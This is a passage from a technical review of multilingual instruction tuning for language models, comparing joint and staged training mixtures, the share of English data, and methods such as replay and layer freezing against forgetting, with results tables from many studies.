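### How many languages a mixture can hold

With equal shares, each language's weight in the mixture shrinks as languages are added, from 1/2 with two languages to 1/52 with 52. Ji and Chen (2024), in *Lucky 52*, tested that whole range with BLOOM at 7.1 billion parameters. They began with English, added Chinese, and then added 50 more languages in alphabetical order from Afrikaans to Xhosa, with 67,000 translated instructions in each. They trained 52 models, each in a new joint run from the same base model on all the languages added so far, so no model was tuned in stages.

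Average accuracy rose slightly with the number of languages on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, XCOPA and XStoryCloze. On a third, XWinograd, accuracy showed no clear trend, and the tuned models scored below the untuned one. Average accuracy dropped sharply on all three tests with the 25th model, which added Korean. The 26th model was also trained on Korean, and Ji and Chen treat the 25th as an outlier, so the drop probably came from a problem with that single, unrepeated run rather than from the Korean data.

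Some languages scored lower as more languages were added to the tuning set. On XCOPA, the correlation between a language's score and the number of tuning languages was 0.63 for Italian and 0.54 for Swahili, but −0.80 for Tamil and −0.46 for Vietnamese. BLOOM's pretraining data included both Tamil and Vietnamese. Ji and Chen also found that a language's score often correlated more strongly with how closely the tuning languages were related to it than with how many there were. For Swahili, the correlation with relatedness reached 0.93, but the measure counts Swahili as its own closest relative, so much of the effect may come from adding Swahili data.

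Ji and Chen increased the amount of training as they added languages. By their formula, the 52-language run made about 8,200 updates, roughly ten times as many as a run on one language. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) kept the computing budget fixed. BLOOM-7B's performance held steady up to 13 or 14 languages, peaked there and then declined, and the full set of 52 never gave the best average. The two results are compatible, because adding a language under a fixed budget leaves fewer examples for the others, while under a growing budget it reduces only their share of the training data. Like Ji and Chen, *English is Not All You Need* kept each language's data constant. It found little harm up to ten languages, except in its smallest model, whose API-calling scores began to slip after four or five.

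Tuning on more languages can also help languages outside the tuning set. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question, using English plus one, two or ten other languages. Accuracy in the tuning languages stayed about the same. In languages without this training, the share of arithmetic answers with reasoning in the language of the question rose from 14% with one added language to 35% with two and 60% with ten.

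### When English crowds out the rest

The usual objection to joint tuning is that real mixtures give English the most weight and low-resource languages little, so those languages gain little. A related finding, known as the "curse of multilinguality", is that scores fall as a model of fixed size is trained on more languages.

Ye and colleagues have direct evidence for the objection. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20,236 pairs in more than 60 languages, then repeated the run with an English translation of every pair added. The second run kept all the examples in other languages, but they had less weight because English now made up more than half of the data. Both models got worse on all three tests that require written answers. On XQuAD, for example, Llama fell from 60.42 to 57.40 and Qwen from 63.61 to 62.34.

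Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *PROM*, looked for the cause in the updates themselves. They adapted Llama-2-7B to one target language at a time, with a mixture of English Alpaca pairs, translated pairs and translation exercises. Leaving out the English pairs gave better results in 8 of 11 comparisons and worse results in one. To explain this they compared gradients, the directions in which each language's examples push the weights. Let g_E be the English gradient, g_T the target language's and η the size of the step. One update then changes the target-language loss by approximately:

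−η × (w_T |g_T|² + w_E g_E·g_T)

English examples help the target language when the two gradients point the same way, which makes the product g_E·g_T positive, and hurt it when the gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative. Lee and colleagues found that adding English data made the gradients of different batches less alike, and they call any low similarity interference. By the formula, though, only a negative product does harm. When the product is near zero, the English examples add nothing but still take up weight.

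Their remedy gives English a different place in the network. Earlier research on Llama-2 had found that its middle layers often predict the English version of the next word before the last layers turn it into the target language. PROM therefore applies the English loss at layer 24 of 32 and the target-language loss at the end:

L = 0.1 × L(layer 24, English) + L(layer 32, target language)

The method sets the first weight to zero for languages in which the model doesn't go through English in this way. It did so for four of the nine languages tested (Arabic, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), dropping the English pairs to counter interference from English.

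The gains are small in absolute terms. Exactly correct answers to reading questions rose from 2.5% with the ordinary mixture to 3.9%, which Lee and colleagues describe as a 50% improvement, and most of the rise came from Thai. On arithmetic in four languages, with 250 problems in each, the average rose from 3.2% to 3.6%, or from 32 to 36 correct answers out of 1,000. The gradient comparison is the more useful part of the study because the same product also applies to staged tuning. When it is negative, a later stage in Thai raises the English loss, and that stage has no English examples to offset the increase.

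Ye and colleagues' CC-Tuning keeps one mixture and uses English inside the network instead of adding English pairs. During training, the model processes each non-English question along with its English translation. A small added component picks the layer whose activations on the English version look most useful, and the method adds those activations to the first layer's output for the original question, just before the answer begins. The loss function doesn't change. Users won't supply an English translation at inference, so a matrix fitted on 1,000 translated pairs estimates the English activations from the original question.

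| Test (average over ten languages) | Llama: joint | Llama: joint plus English copies | Llama: CC-Tuning | Qwen: joint | Qwen: joint plus English copies | Qwen: CC-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 31.88 | 35.02 | 38.42 | 48.23 | 50.76 | 51.00 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 65.23 | 65.13 | 70.60 | 70.06 | 71.63 | 71.43 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 40.20 | 39.62 | 40.74 | 50.05 | 48.80 | 49.65 |
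| MKQA (open questions) | 14.64 | 13.28 | 15.94 | 14.73 | 13.05 | 14.84 |
| XQuAD (reading) | 60.42 | 57.40 | 61.85 | 63.61 | 62.34 | 63.72 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 12.27 | 12.04 | 12.88 | 12.40 | 12.20 | 12.50 |

Llama improved on every test and Qwen on five of six, mostly by tiny amounts. The largest gain, on XNLI, should be read with caution because the jointly tuned Llama scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the test's three possible answers. Training took 12% to 16% longer than ordinary joint tuning. Neither PROM nor CC-Tuning was compared with staged tuning, so their results show that the mixture can be improved, but not that mixing beats a second stage.

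More English data can also help other languages. When Mofakhami and colleagues increased the amount of English reasoning data in their mixture, mathematics scores rose across languages. Scores on open-ended writing barely changed, and 10% of the English data worked as well as all of it. The best weight for English probably depends on whether the English examples teach something, such as mathematics, that the other languages' data lack.

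### What developers report

Several recent reports describe tuning on all languages in a single mixture. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages. After continued pretraining (further training on plain text), its developers tune the model on instructions and translations together, partly to restore instruction-following that the pretraining may have damaged. The main instruction set has about 600,000 examples in ten languages, 53% of them English. The developers weight it 3:1:1 against two translation sets, so English instructions make up just under a third of the mixture. *The Art of Asking* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, started from the base version of Cohere's CommandR7B and used mixtures of about 590,000 examples. About 48% of the examples were new multilingual data, and most of the rest were standard English material.

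Mofakhami and colleagues, who work at Cohere and its research lab, give the most explicit reasons for mixing languages in one run. They trained their released model on English reasoning, a small amount of translated reasoning in 44 other languages, and about 4.9 million ordinary instruction examples in 67 languages. They included the instruction examples so that the model wouldn't forget languages missing from the reasoning data. They also tried training an English reasoning model further on the other languages. This staged model reasoned in the user's language more often than the jointly trained model, but its answers were less accurate and its reasoning sometimes drifted into other languages. When the joint model failed to use the right language, it consistently fell back to English.

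The makers of some of the most widely used open models disclose much less. According to Mofakhami and colleagues, Qwen3's developers don't release their post-training data, and the languages of its reasoning examples are unknown. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers say they optimised it for Chinese and English and that it may reason in English when the question is in another language. NVIDIA published more with the second release of its Nemotron data, which has prompts and answers in five languages besides English but keeps the reasoning in English. Even a published dataset shows only which languages a developer used, not whether they went into one run or several.

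## Mostly English with a small share of other languages

In a joint run, a language with 1% of the instruction pairs has only 1% of the weight in the loss, but this small share may work if the model has little left to learn. If its pretraining data included plenty of Russian, the model has already learned the words, the grammar and many of the facts it needs to answer a Russian question. English instruction data then teach it how to give a useful answer, which is mostly the same skill in any language. It still has to learn a few habits, such as answering a Russian question in Russian, and a few dozen examples may be enough for that.

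If this is correct, a developer can spend almost the whole budget on good English data and add a handful of translated examples per language. The order of the languages would also hardly matter, because staged and joint tuning would draw on the same pretraining and English data, and the few examples in other languages could be added at any point.

### Forty examples in eleven languages

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, which Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. They started from 4,640 English examples: 1,000 from LIMA, a small set chosen for quality, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that crowdworkers wrote. They used Google Translate to translate these into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.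 Each mixture contained every example once, so each translation replaced the English original.

A model's Finnish score, for instance, came from comparing it with a reference model tuned on all 4,640 examples in Finnish. A larger PaLM 2 model picked the better of the two models' answers to each of 617 test instructions. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. A model won if the judge picked its answer both times, and the two tied if the verdict changed with the order.

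Score = 100 × (wins + 0.5 × ties) / 617

A score of 50 therefore means parity with the Finnish-only model, not with English, and is easier to reach if the reference model is weak. Native speakers rated the reference models well in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, but nobody checked the other eight. The judge agreed with human raters between 75% (Hebrew) and 79.5% (English) of the time, 2.5 to 7 points less often than two humans agreed with each other.

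Tuning on any one language helped in the others. Tuning on English gave the best average across languages and tuning on Hindi gave the worst, but the Hindi-tuned model still scored over 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

Shaham and colleagues then spread a percentage of the examples evenly over all 12 languages and kept the rest in English. The first step, 1%, included about 40 non-English examples, or fewer than four per language, and scores in the other languages rose markedly. A batch of 128 examples held about one that wasn't in English, but training lasted up to 2,000 batches, so the model may have trained on each of the 40 more than 50 times.

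English scores fell as the English share shrank. When the data was split evenly, with about 387 examples in each language, the model matched or beat the reference models in eight of 12 languages, even though each reference model had 12 times as much data in its own language. Translation may partly explain this, since the reference models were trained only on machine translations, while the mixture included some original English.

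The 1% mixture also helped in languages it didn't include. In a second set of runs, the non-English examples came only from Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, and scores rose in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese as well. Splitting the budget equally among more languages raised the average score in these six languages, which reached almost 50 with three or four tuning languages and then levelled off.

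Part of that rise may be due to English, the language that transfers best. Shaham and colleagues added languages in three orders, and English joined second in one, third in another and fourth in the last, so every four-language mixture included it. Variety does seem to help by itself, though, because models tuned on random pairs of languages beat models tuned on either language alone, and only one of the six pairs contained English.

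All 12 languages were among the 50 with the most text in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The "unseen" languages were missing only from the tuning data, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages that are scarce in the pretraining data.

### Two or three languages in English-centred models

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, asked a similar question about models with far less multilingual pretraining. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining documents were about 90% English. They began with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 300 translated prompts on a six-point scale, and any answer in the wrong language got the lowest grade.

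A model tuned only on English answered poorly in most other languages. Scores jumped in most of the languages tested when the tuning data included 200 Spanish conversations, or 6.25% of the total. They levelled off once the data included English, Spanish and Russian. The model did about as well in languages missing from the tuning data as in those included, and its English scores didn't change even when 31% of the conversations were in other languages.

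Kew and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from new topics in the Spanish conversations. They repeated the runs with translations of the English conversations and got the same result. When they kept the number of non-English conversations at 400 and spread them over more languages, scores rose with each added language. Adding more Spanish conversations alone helped less. They suggest that the tuning teaches a simple mapping from the language of the question to the language of the answer. That would explain why variety matters, since a model tuned on English and Spanish could learn a rule specific to Spanish, while a model tuned on several languages would be more likely to learn to answer in the user's language.

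The gain depended on pretraining. Kew and colleagues grouped the test languages by how much text Llama 2 had in each:

| Group | Languages | Text in Llama 2's pretraining | Effect on dialogue of adding languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | German, French, Swedish, Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Italian | 2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens | Large gain, then a plateau |
| Medium | Portuguese, Vietnamese, Korean, Finnish, Hungarian, Norwegian, Bulgarian, Slovenian | 0.2 to 1.8 billion tokens | Large gain, then a plateau |
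| Low | Greek, Hindi, Icelandic | Unknown, probably small | Scores stayed low |

The amount needed was a small share of the whole. Slovenian made up about 0.01% of Llama 2's documents and still counted as medium. Below that level, the answers looked plausible at first but were mostly nonsense on closer reading.

Kew and colleagues' results with other models support this explanation. Falcon 7B, which they estimate had even less non-English text, gained only in some major European languages and Chinese. After the same tuning, Llama 3 8B, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, did much better in Greek and Hindi than Llama 2 7B, pretrained on 2 trillion, but was still weak in Icelandic. They suspect that Llama 3's data contained much more Greek and Hindi, although Meta hasn't published the mixture. Llama 2 70B, the largest open model in any of these tests, often matched its English quality in high-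 and medium-resource languages, but only with a second language in the tuning data, and it remained poor in low-resource languages.

The two studies' findings on pretraining are compatible because they concern transfer in different directions. Shaham and colleagues looked at transfer from a language, and found only a weak correlation of 0.22 between its share of the pretraining data and its usefulness as a tuning language. Kew and colleagues measured transfer to a language. A language can be a mediocre source of instruction data and still need plenty of pretraining text before a model can answer in it.

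### Replying in the right language and doing the task

PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also behaved differently before any multilingual examples were added. Shaham and colleagues tuned PaLM 2 models on a single language and prompted them in a different one, and 239 of the 240 answers they checked were in the language of the prompt. English-centred models such as Llama 2 often answer in the wrong language. Kew and colleagues penalised such answers, so much of the gain they measured could come from the model switching to the user's language rather than answering better.

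Their other tests show the same pattern. Adding languages gave no consistent gain on a common-sense test answered with a letter from A to E, and none on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Gains were marginal on questions about a passage, where the prompt supplied the opening words of the answer in the user's language. Sentence simplification, which requires free writing in the language of the input, improved much as dialogue did. Llama 2 learned to reply to Icelandic prompts in Icelandic almost every time, but the replies made little sense.

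This can't explain the PaLM 2 result, because that model already replied in the right language. The 40 examples must have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them fuller or better organised, but Shaham and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. So the same recipe may have worked in the two studies for different reasons.

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, which makes it easier to separate the language a model reasons in from the accuracy of its answers. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested smaller open models derived from DeepSeek-R1. When they gave the 32-billion-parameter version competition mathematics in French and asked it to reason in French, it reasoned in English 97% of the time. They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language to force it to use that language.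 Across 11 languages, the share of reasoning in the requested language rose from 46% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier school arithmetic, accuracy stayed at about 70%.

Qi and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion version on 100 or 250 worked mathematics problems in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made the model more likely to reason in the chosen language, but accuracy still suffered. A small share of examples can thus change the language a model reasons in without giving it the same skill in that language.

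Reasoning also seems to require more tuning languages than chat does. Mofakhami and colleagues found that reasoning in the user's language kept spreading to languages outside the tuning set as they raised the number of added languages from two to ten. Chat quality in PaLM 2 and Llama 2 levelled off well before ten languages.

The claim that order hardly matters is an inference, because neither Shaham and colleagues nor Kew and colleagues varied the order of training. If a few dozen examples can teach a model to reply in the user's language, that habit is probably also easy to overwrite. In the X-CIT experiments of Wu and colleagues, Llama-2 often replied in English after its English stage, and a short second stage in the target language seems to have corrected this. Order should therefore matter little as long as every stage keeps some examples in other languages, but an English-only stage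 at the end could undo the habit. Similarly, a small share of English might protect English in a later non-English stage, though this needs separate evidence. Refusing harmful requests is also a habit, but none of these studies measured whether it spreads across languages in the same way.

### Tests on newer open models

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, came closest to repeating the experiment on newer models. They used full fine-tuning on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Aya 23, a multilingual model family from Cohere, at 7 and 35 billion parameters. Every run had the same 10,000 English examples, plus up to 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o rated answers to 200 prompts per language from 1 to 5, and answers in the wrong language got a 1. The table averages these ratings over the four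 added languages and over three that no run included (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese).

| Model | Test languages | English only | 400 examples per added language | 5,000 per added language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 4.05 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| | Added | 2.61 | 2.82 | 3.12 |
| | Absent | 1.89 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Aya 23 7B | English | 4.19 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| | Added | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.81 |
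| | Absent | 3.49 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Aya 23 35B | English | 4.58 | 4.55 | 4.49 |
| | Added | 4.21 | 4.25 | 4.24 |
| | Absent | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.30 |

The 2024 result held up well for Aya 23 7B. A few hundred examples per language were enough for the full gain, and languages outside the tuning data improved almost as much as those in it. The 35-billion-parameter model did nearly as well when tuned on English data alone.

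Llama 3.1, which Shimabucoro and colleagues believe had less multilingual pretraining, gained more but ended far lower. Its rating rose from 2.70 to 3.38 in Portuguese but only from 1.44 to 1.71 in Arabic. Adding data in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese raised ratings in the other languages, but the gap between the two groups stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 points.

English ratings barely changed in the smaller models, even when English made up only a third of the examples. This design kept the number of English examples fixed, whereas Shaham and colleagues replaced English examples. The drop in English performance they saw probably came from having too few English examples, so a developer who can add data without removing any may avoid it.

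Single runs are noisy, however. Llama's average in the four added languages was 3.09 with 200 examples per language, 2.82 with 400 and 3.15 with 800. Aya 23 7B has three sets of ratings for English-only tuning, apparently from the same set-up, and its Korean rating ranges from 3.44 to 3.69. These differences are as large as some of the gains, so it is uncertain exactly where the curve flattens.

For Aya 23 7B, scores in other languages relative to English rose by 22.7% on school arithmetic, compared with 6.8% on instruction following, but took about 13 times as many examples to peak. The first 400 examples per language gave the steepest gains. The 35-billion-parameter model again needed few or no extra examples. When Shimabucoro and colleagues mixed arithmetic, summarisation and general instructions in one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's best arithmetic score dropped by 8%, but the larger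 model matched its earlier peak of 68% with fewer arithmetic examples. Larger models therefore seem to suit a mostly English mixture better, at least in languages they know well.

The choice of languages in the small share may also matter. With only Spanish and French added to English, Aya 23 7B's Arabic rating fell from 3.45 to 3.24 and its Chinese rating from 3.30 to 3.04 at the largest amount of data. With Japanese and Chinese added instead, Arabic rose from 3.33 to 3.62 and Korean from 3.52 to 3.75, while Spanish and French stayed about the same. Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that languages in the Latin alphabet don't help much in languages written in other scripts, although arithmetic results were slightly better with Spanish and French.

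The ratings are noisy, so this is suggestive at best. Shaham and colleagues found no clear effect of script when they tuned PaLM 2 separately on each of seven Slavic languages. Croatian and Czech, which use the Latin alphabet, transferred better to Russian than Serbian did, although Serbian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian. The languages they tested are closely related, so the finding may not apply to French and Arabic.

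### Languages barely present in pretraining

All eight languages in the Shimabucoro study have plenty of text on the web. *English is Not All You Need* includes languages with less, but it mixes languages in equal shares, so it helps determine how many languages a developer needs but not how small their share can be. With the newer Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, high-resource languages did almost as well after training on a variety of other languages as after training on the language itself, and scores leveled off as more languages were added. Low-resource languages gained more from each added language and often did better when the tuning data included them, especially in the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

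That is more encouraging than the Llama 2 result, in which low-resource languages barely improved. One likely reason is that the newer models had seen more text in those languages. The tasks may also have helped, because a model can get an arithmetic answer or an API call right without writing good prose. For open-ended writing, *XL-Suite* (2025) found that tuning on examples whose prompt and answer are in different languages improved ordinary answers in both English and other languages. Each model improved most in the languages it had seen in pretraining, and this pattern was clearest in the Qwen and Aya models.

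Where pretraining text is scarce, a model may understand a language much better than it writes it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *X-Instruction*, tuned Llama-2-7B on 3,000 examples with Swahili instructions and either Swahili or English answers, and did the same in Urdu. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10:

| Instruction | Answer in the same language | Answer in English |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2.04 | 5.50 |
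| Urdu | 1.35 | 7.10 |

The model evidently understood much of a Swahili or Urdu instruction, since it answered far better in English. It still hadn't learned to write Urdu after 3,000 examples, though 40 were enough for PaLM 2.

Li and colleagues got better results with a different kind of data. They used web pages in the low-resource language as the answers and had a model write an English instruction for each one, which gave 32,000 examples per language with answers people had written in their own language. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's in Bengali, Swahili and Urdu. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 tuned on these examples won 55.0% of the comparisons on average, compared with 28.1% for the same model tuned on a translation of the larger Alpaca set. The web-page models also kept about 90% of their quality when the instructions were in the low-resource language, although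 their new training examples had instructions only in English. In these languages, the tuning data have to supply some of the text that pretraining lacked, which a few dozen examples can't do.

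## When English survives a multilingual second stage

Aggarwal and colleagues found that English performance survived the MultiAlpaca stage in models they had tuned on Alpaca, but not in published instruct models, the usual starting point for developers who add languages. After the same stage, the average English score fell from 0.449 to 0.332 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0.372 to 0.178 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

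| English test | Mistral instruct | After MultiAlpaca | Llama instruct | After MultiAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.735 | 0.182 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| MMLU | 0.575 | 0.533 | 0.340 | 0.239 |
| HellaSwag | 0.641 | 0.416 | 0.533 | 0.278 |
| XLSum (English) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.449 | 0.332 | 0.372 | 0.178 |

Mistral kept most of its knowledge, and its MMLU score fell by 0.042, but it won fewer than half as many AlpacaEval comparisons as before. Llama stopped following most of IFEval's checkable instructions, and its scores on MMLU and HellaSwag dropped to about chance level. Tuning on the larger MOpenOrca set reduced scores more, to 0.30 for Mistral and 0.138 for Llama. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that translation models also forgot more after tuning on about 54 million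 sentences than after tuning on 100,000.

### Two measures of similarity

Aggarwal and colleagues blame a mismatch between the instructions in the two stages. Alpaca and MultiAlpaca share their seed tasks, so the second stage mostly repeats familiar skills in new languages. Nothing comparable links MultiAlpaca to the data behind the instruct models. To support this idea the group needed a number for how alike two datasets are, and they define two such measures. One compares the texts:

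Embedding similarity = E(D₁) · E(D₂)

An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The group used LaBSE, which gives a sentence and its translations similar lists. They embedded 500 random examples from each dataset, averaged the results and scaled each average to length 1 to get E(D₁) and E(D₂). The product is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

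Alpaca and MultiAlpaca score 0.924, and OpenOrca and MOpenOrca score 0.953. The instruct tuning and MultiAlpaca score 0.746. Because the instruct models come without their tuning data, this last score is based on their responses to MT-Bench, a set of English test questions. Those responses are a rough guide to the training data, and part of the gap may only reflect how MT-Bench's questions differ from Alpaca's.

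The other measure compares models. The group takes two copies of the same base model, each tuned on a different dataset, and averages the distance between their corresponding parameters:

Parameter difference = (1/n) × Σᵢ ‖wᵢ(Θ₁) − wᵢ(Θ₂)‖₂

Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the two tuned models, and wᵢ is the i-th of their n parameters. A smaller value means more similar training. The group compared each model with a Mistral-7B tuned on MultiAlpaca and divided by the largest result, getting 0.29 for Alpaca, 0.55 for OpenOrca and 1.00 for the instruct model.

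That ranking fits the explanation, but parameters also move further apart the longer and harder a model trains. The instruct model's maker used its own training schedule, so that model could be far from the others because it had more training, whatever its instructions were like. A large change in the weights also doesn't have to mean a large loss in performance. In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* (2026), swapping half the parameters between a base model and a version of it with continued pretraining in a new language reduced performance by only 0.3%.

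### Representation drift

If mismatched data disturb a model more, the disturbance should be visible in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Aggarwal and colleagues ran MT-Bench questions through each model before and after the second stage and recorded the average activations of every layer. These form a matrix X with l rows, one per layer, and d columns, one per position in the activation list. They then compute:

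X̄ = X − μ, where μ is the average of the rows

Σ = X̄ᵀX̄ / (l − 1)

Drift = ‖Σ(after stage 2) − Σ(after stage 1)‖₂

The covariance matrix Σ measures how strongly each pair of activation positions varies together. The drift is zero if the second stage leaves Σ unchanged. The formula gives one number for the whole model because Σ pools the layers. The group plots a curve over layers, so its curves must come from a layer-level variant of the formula.

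In Mistral, MultiAlpaca tuning caused three to four times as much representation drift after instruct tuning as after Alpaca tuning, mostly in the upper layers. In Llama, the gap was larger and appeared in all layers. The group concludes that representation shift is the "primary driver" of the loss of English.

Two of their own results make that hard to accept. Freezing the ten layers that had changed most during Mistral's instruct tuning confined the drift to fewer layers, but the English average was 0.294, lower than the 0.332 without freezing. For Llama, the MultiAlpaca stage lowered scores in both English and other languages. They suggest that the data caused too little drift for Llama to improve in the other languages, but the same run is their clearest case of too much drift for English.

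Drift and loss would be correlated even if drift did no harm. Any training that changes how a model answers English questions will also change its activations on those questions, so a third factor, such as the strength of the updates, could cause both drift and loss.

### What else differed between the runs

Every matched run in the study began with a base model that the group had tuned on English, and every mismatched run began with an instruct model. Similarity is therefore confounded with the starting score and with everything else the makers of the instruct models did to them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began at 0.735 on IFEval, so its score had more room to drop than that of the Alpaca-tuned Llama, which began at 0.277.

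Llama lost more than the advantage it had from starting as an instruct model. Across the four tests other than XLSum, it ended at 0.200 from the instruct start and 0.311 from the Alpaca start. If the instruct model's higher starting scores fully explained its drop, it would have ended near the level of the Alpaca-tuned model. Mistral roughly followed that pattern. Its final scores on IFEval, AlpacaEval and MMLU average 0.382 from the instruct start and 0.376 from the Alpaca start, and only HellaSwag separates them, at 0.416 from the instruct start and 0.616 from the Alpaca start.

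The quality of the new data is another possible explanation. MultiAlpaca's answers come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and an instruct model may already write better ones. *CroCo* (2026) tested two models that were multilingual from the start, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Aya, and found that tuning them on translated data lowered scores in nearly every language, by between 0.1 and 11.3 points. The smallest drop was in English. Keeping only the answers that a reward model rated highly reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers over the other, never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points when the models had generated the answers themselves. This fits earlier findings that tuning hurts performance when the training answers aren't clearly better than the model's own.

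A score can also fall because of how a model formats its answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of tuning models to reason in Greek, concludes that almost nothing the models seemed to forget was really lost. An apparent loss of common sense was due to answer format. The real loss was that some models became worse at following the requested answer format, and the training recipe caused this.

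Prompt format is a plausible reason for Llama's near-chance scores. The base model scored well above chance on both tests after MultiAlpaca alone, so that dataset doesn't erase Llama's knowledge. The instruct version scored only 0.340 on MMLU before the second stage. Instruct models are usually trained with markers around the user's message, and a test or tuning run that handles those markers differently could lower a model's scores without affecting its knowledge.

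### Adding some English back

Replaying English examples is the simplest protection. Aggarwal and colleagues could not replay the instruct models' original data, so they used English examples similar to the second-stage data. They enlarged the MultiAlpaca set by 10% with examples from its English counterpart, which made training about 10% longer. In another version, which they call generative replay, the instruct model wrote new answers to the English instructions before the second stage began. This is meant to keep the model close to how it answered before.

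They compared both with LoRA and with layer freezing. One freezing method froze the ten layers that instruction tuning had changed most, and another, Spectrum, froze the half of the layers whose weights differed most from random noise. The MOpenOrca column of the table leaves out XLSum, so it averages four tests instead of five.

| English average | Mistral, MultiAlpaca | Llama, MultiAlpaca | Mistral, MOpenOrca |
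|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 0.449 | 0.372 | 0.529 |
| No protection | 0.332 | 0.178 | 0.376 |
| 10% English, original answers | 0.404 | 0.345 | 0.341 |
| 5% English, model-written answers | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.320 |
| 10% English, model-written answers | 0.394 | 0.173 | 0.324 |
| LoRA | 0.341 | 0.142 | 0.469 |
| Freezing the ten most changed layers | 0.294 | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Freezing with Spectrum | 0.363 | 0.329 | 0.431 |

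With MultiAlpaca, replaying the original English answers worked best for both models. It recovered about three fifths of Mistral's loss and, excluding MMLU, just over half of Llama's. Including MMLU makes Llama's recovery look nearly complete, because its MMLU score rose to 0.603, far above the 0.340 it started with. A small share of English examples can't have taught it that much, so the knowledge must have been there throughout.

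With replay, Mistral matched or beat its starting scores on IFEval, MMLU and HellaSwag, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 0.35 to 0.08, lower than the 0.15 it kept without any protection. Llama's win rate with replay was 0.02. AlpacaEval is the closest of the five tests to what users see. The replayed answers may have pulled both models towards a plainer style. With 5% model-written answers, Mistral's win rate was 0.17.

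With MOpenOrca, the ranking reversed. All three kinds of replay left Mistral's English below that of the unprotected model, while LoRA and Spectrum kept more of it. But LoRA showed no measurable gain in other languages, where its average on question-answering and summarisation tests fell from 0.203 before the second stage to 0.183. LoRA's Llama run with MultiAlpaca scored near zero on reading questions in other languages, which looks more like a failed run than a property of the method. Mixing English and multilingual OpenOrca data in one run also gave unusually poor results in the same study, so replay's poor results with MOpenOrca may come from the data or the training settings.

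*Alif* (2025) describes a practical project that also used replay, mixing some English data into the tuning of an Urdu version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored higher than Llama's own instruct model on English tests of common sense and school science but slightly lower on MMLU, mostly in science, engineering and the humanities. There was no version tuned only on Urdu, so it's unclear how much the English data contributed to these results.

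Freezing may work better when English data are used to choose which weights to freeze. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained the instruct versions of OLMo 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, on plain text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. OLMo 2's tuning data is public, so they could run 500 of its English examples through the model and score each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations it receives. They summed the scores over each column of a weight matrix and froze the top half of the columns.

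Full fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on English chat, instruction-following and arithmetic tests by an average of 34.1%. Freezing weight matrices at random limited the drop to 18.0%, a form of LoRA limited it to 9.0%, and freezing the high-scoring columns limited it to 5.9%. Unlike LoRA, freezing the columns still let the model learn the new languages about as well as full fine-tuning did. The training text contained no instructions, which makes this setting harsher for an instruct model than a second stage of instruction tuning.

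### What continued pretraining loses first

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) tracks the loss step by step. It also studies continued pretraining of base models on billions of words of plain text, so it isn't direct evidence about instruction tuning. But it isolates the ability to work out a task from the prompt, which instruction tuning also relies on.

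Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain to measure that ability separately from knowledge of a language. Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as lists of three numbers each followed by the largest, and then a new list for the model to complete, without stating the rule. They trained Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English, and tested it on Copain and on multiple-choice questions in Basque.

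| Llama 2 7B | Basque questions (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.43 | 44.67 |
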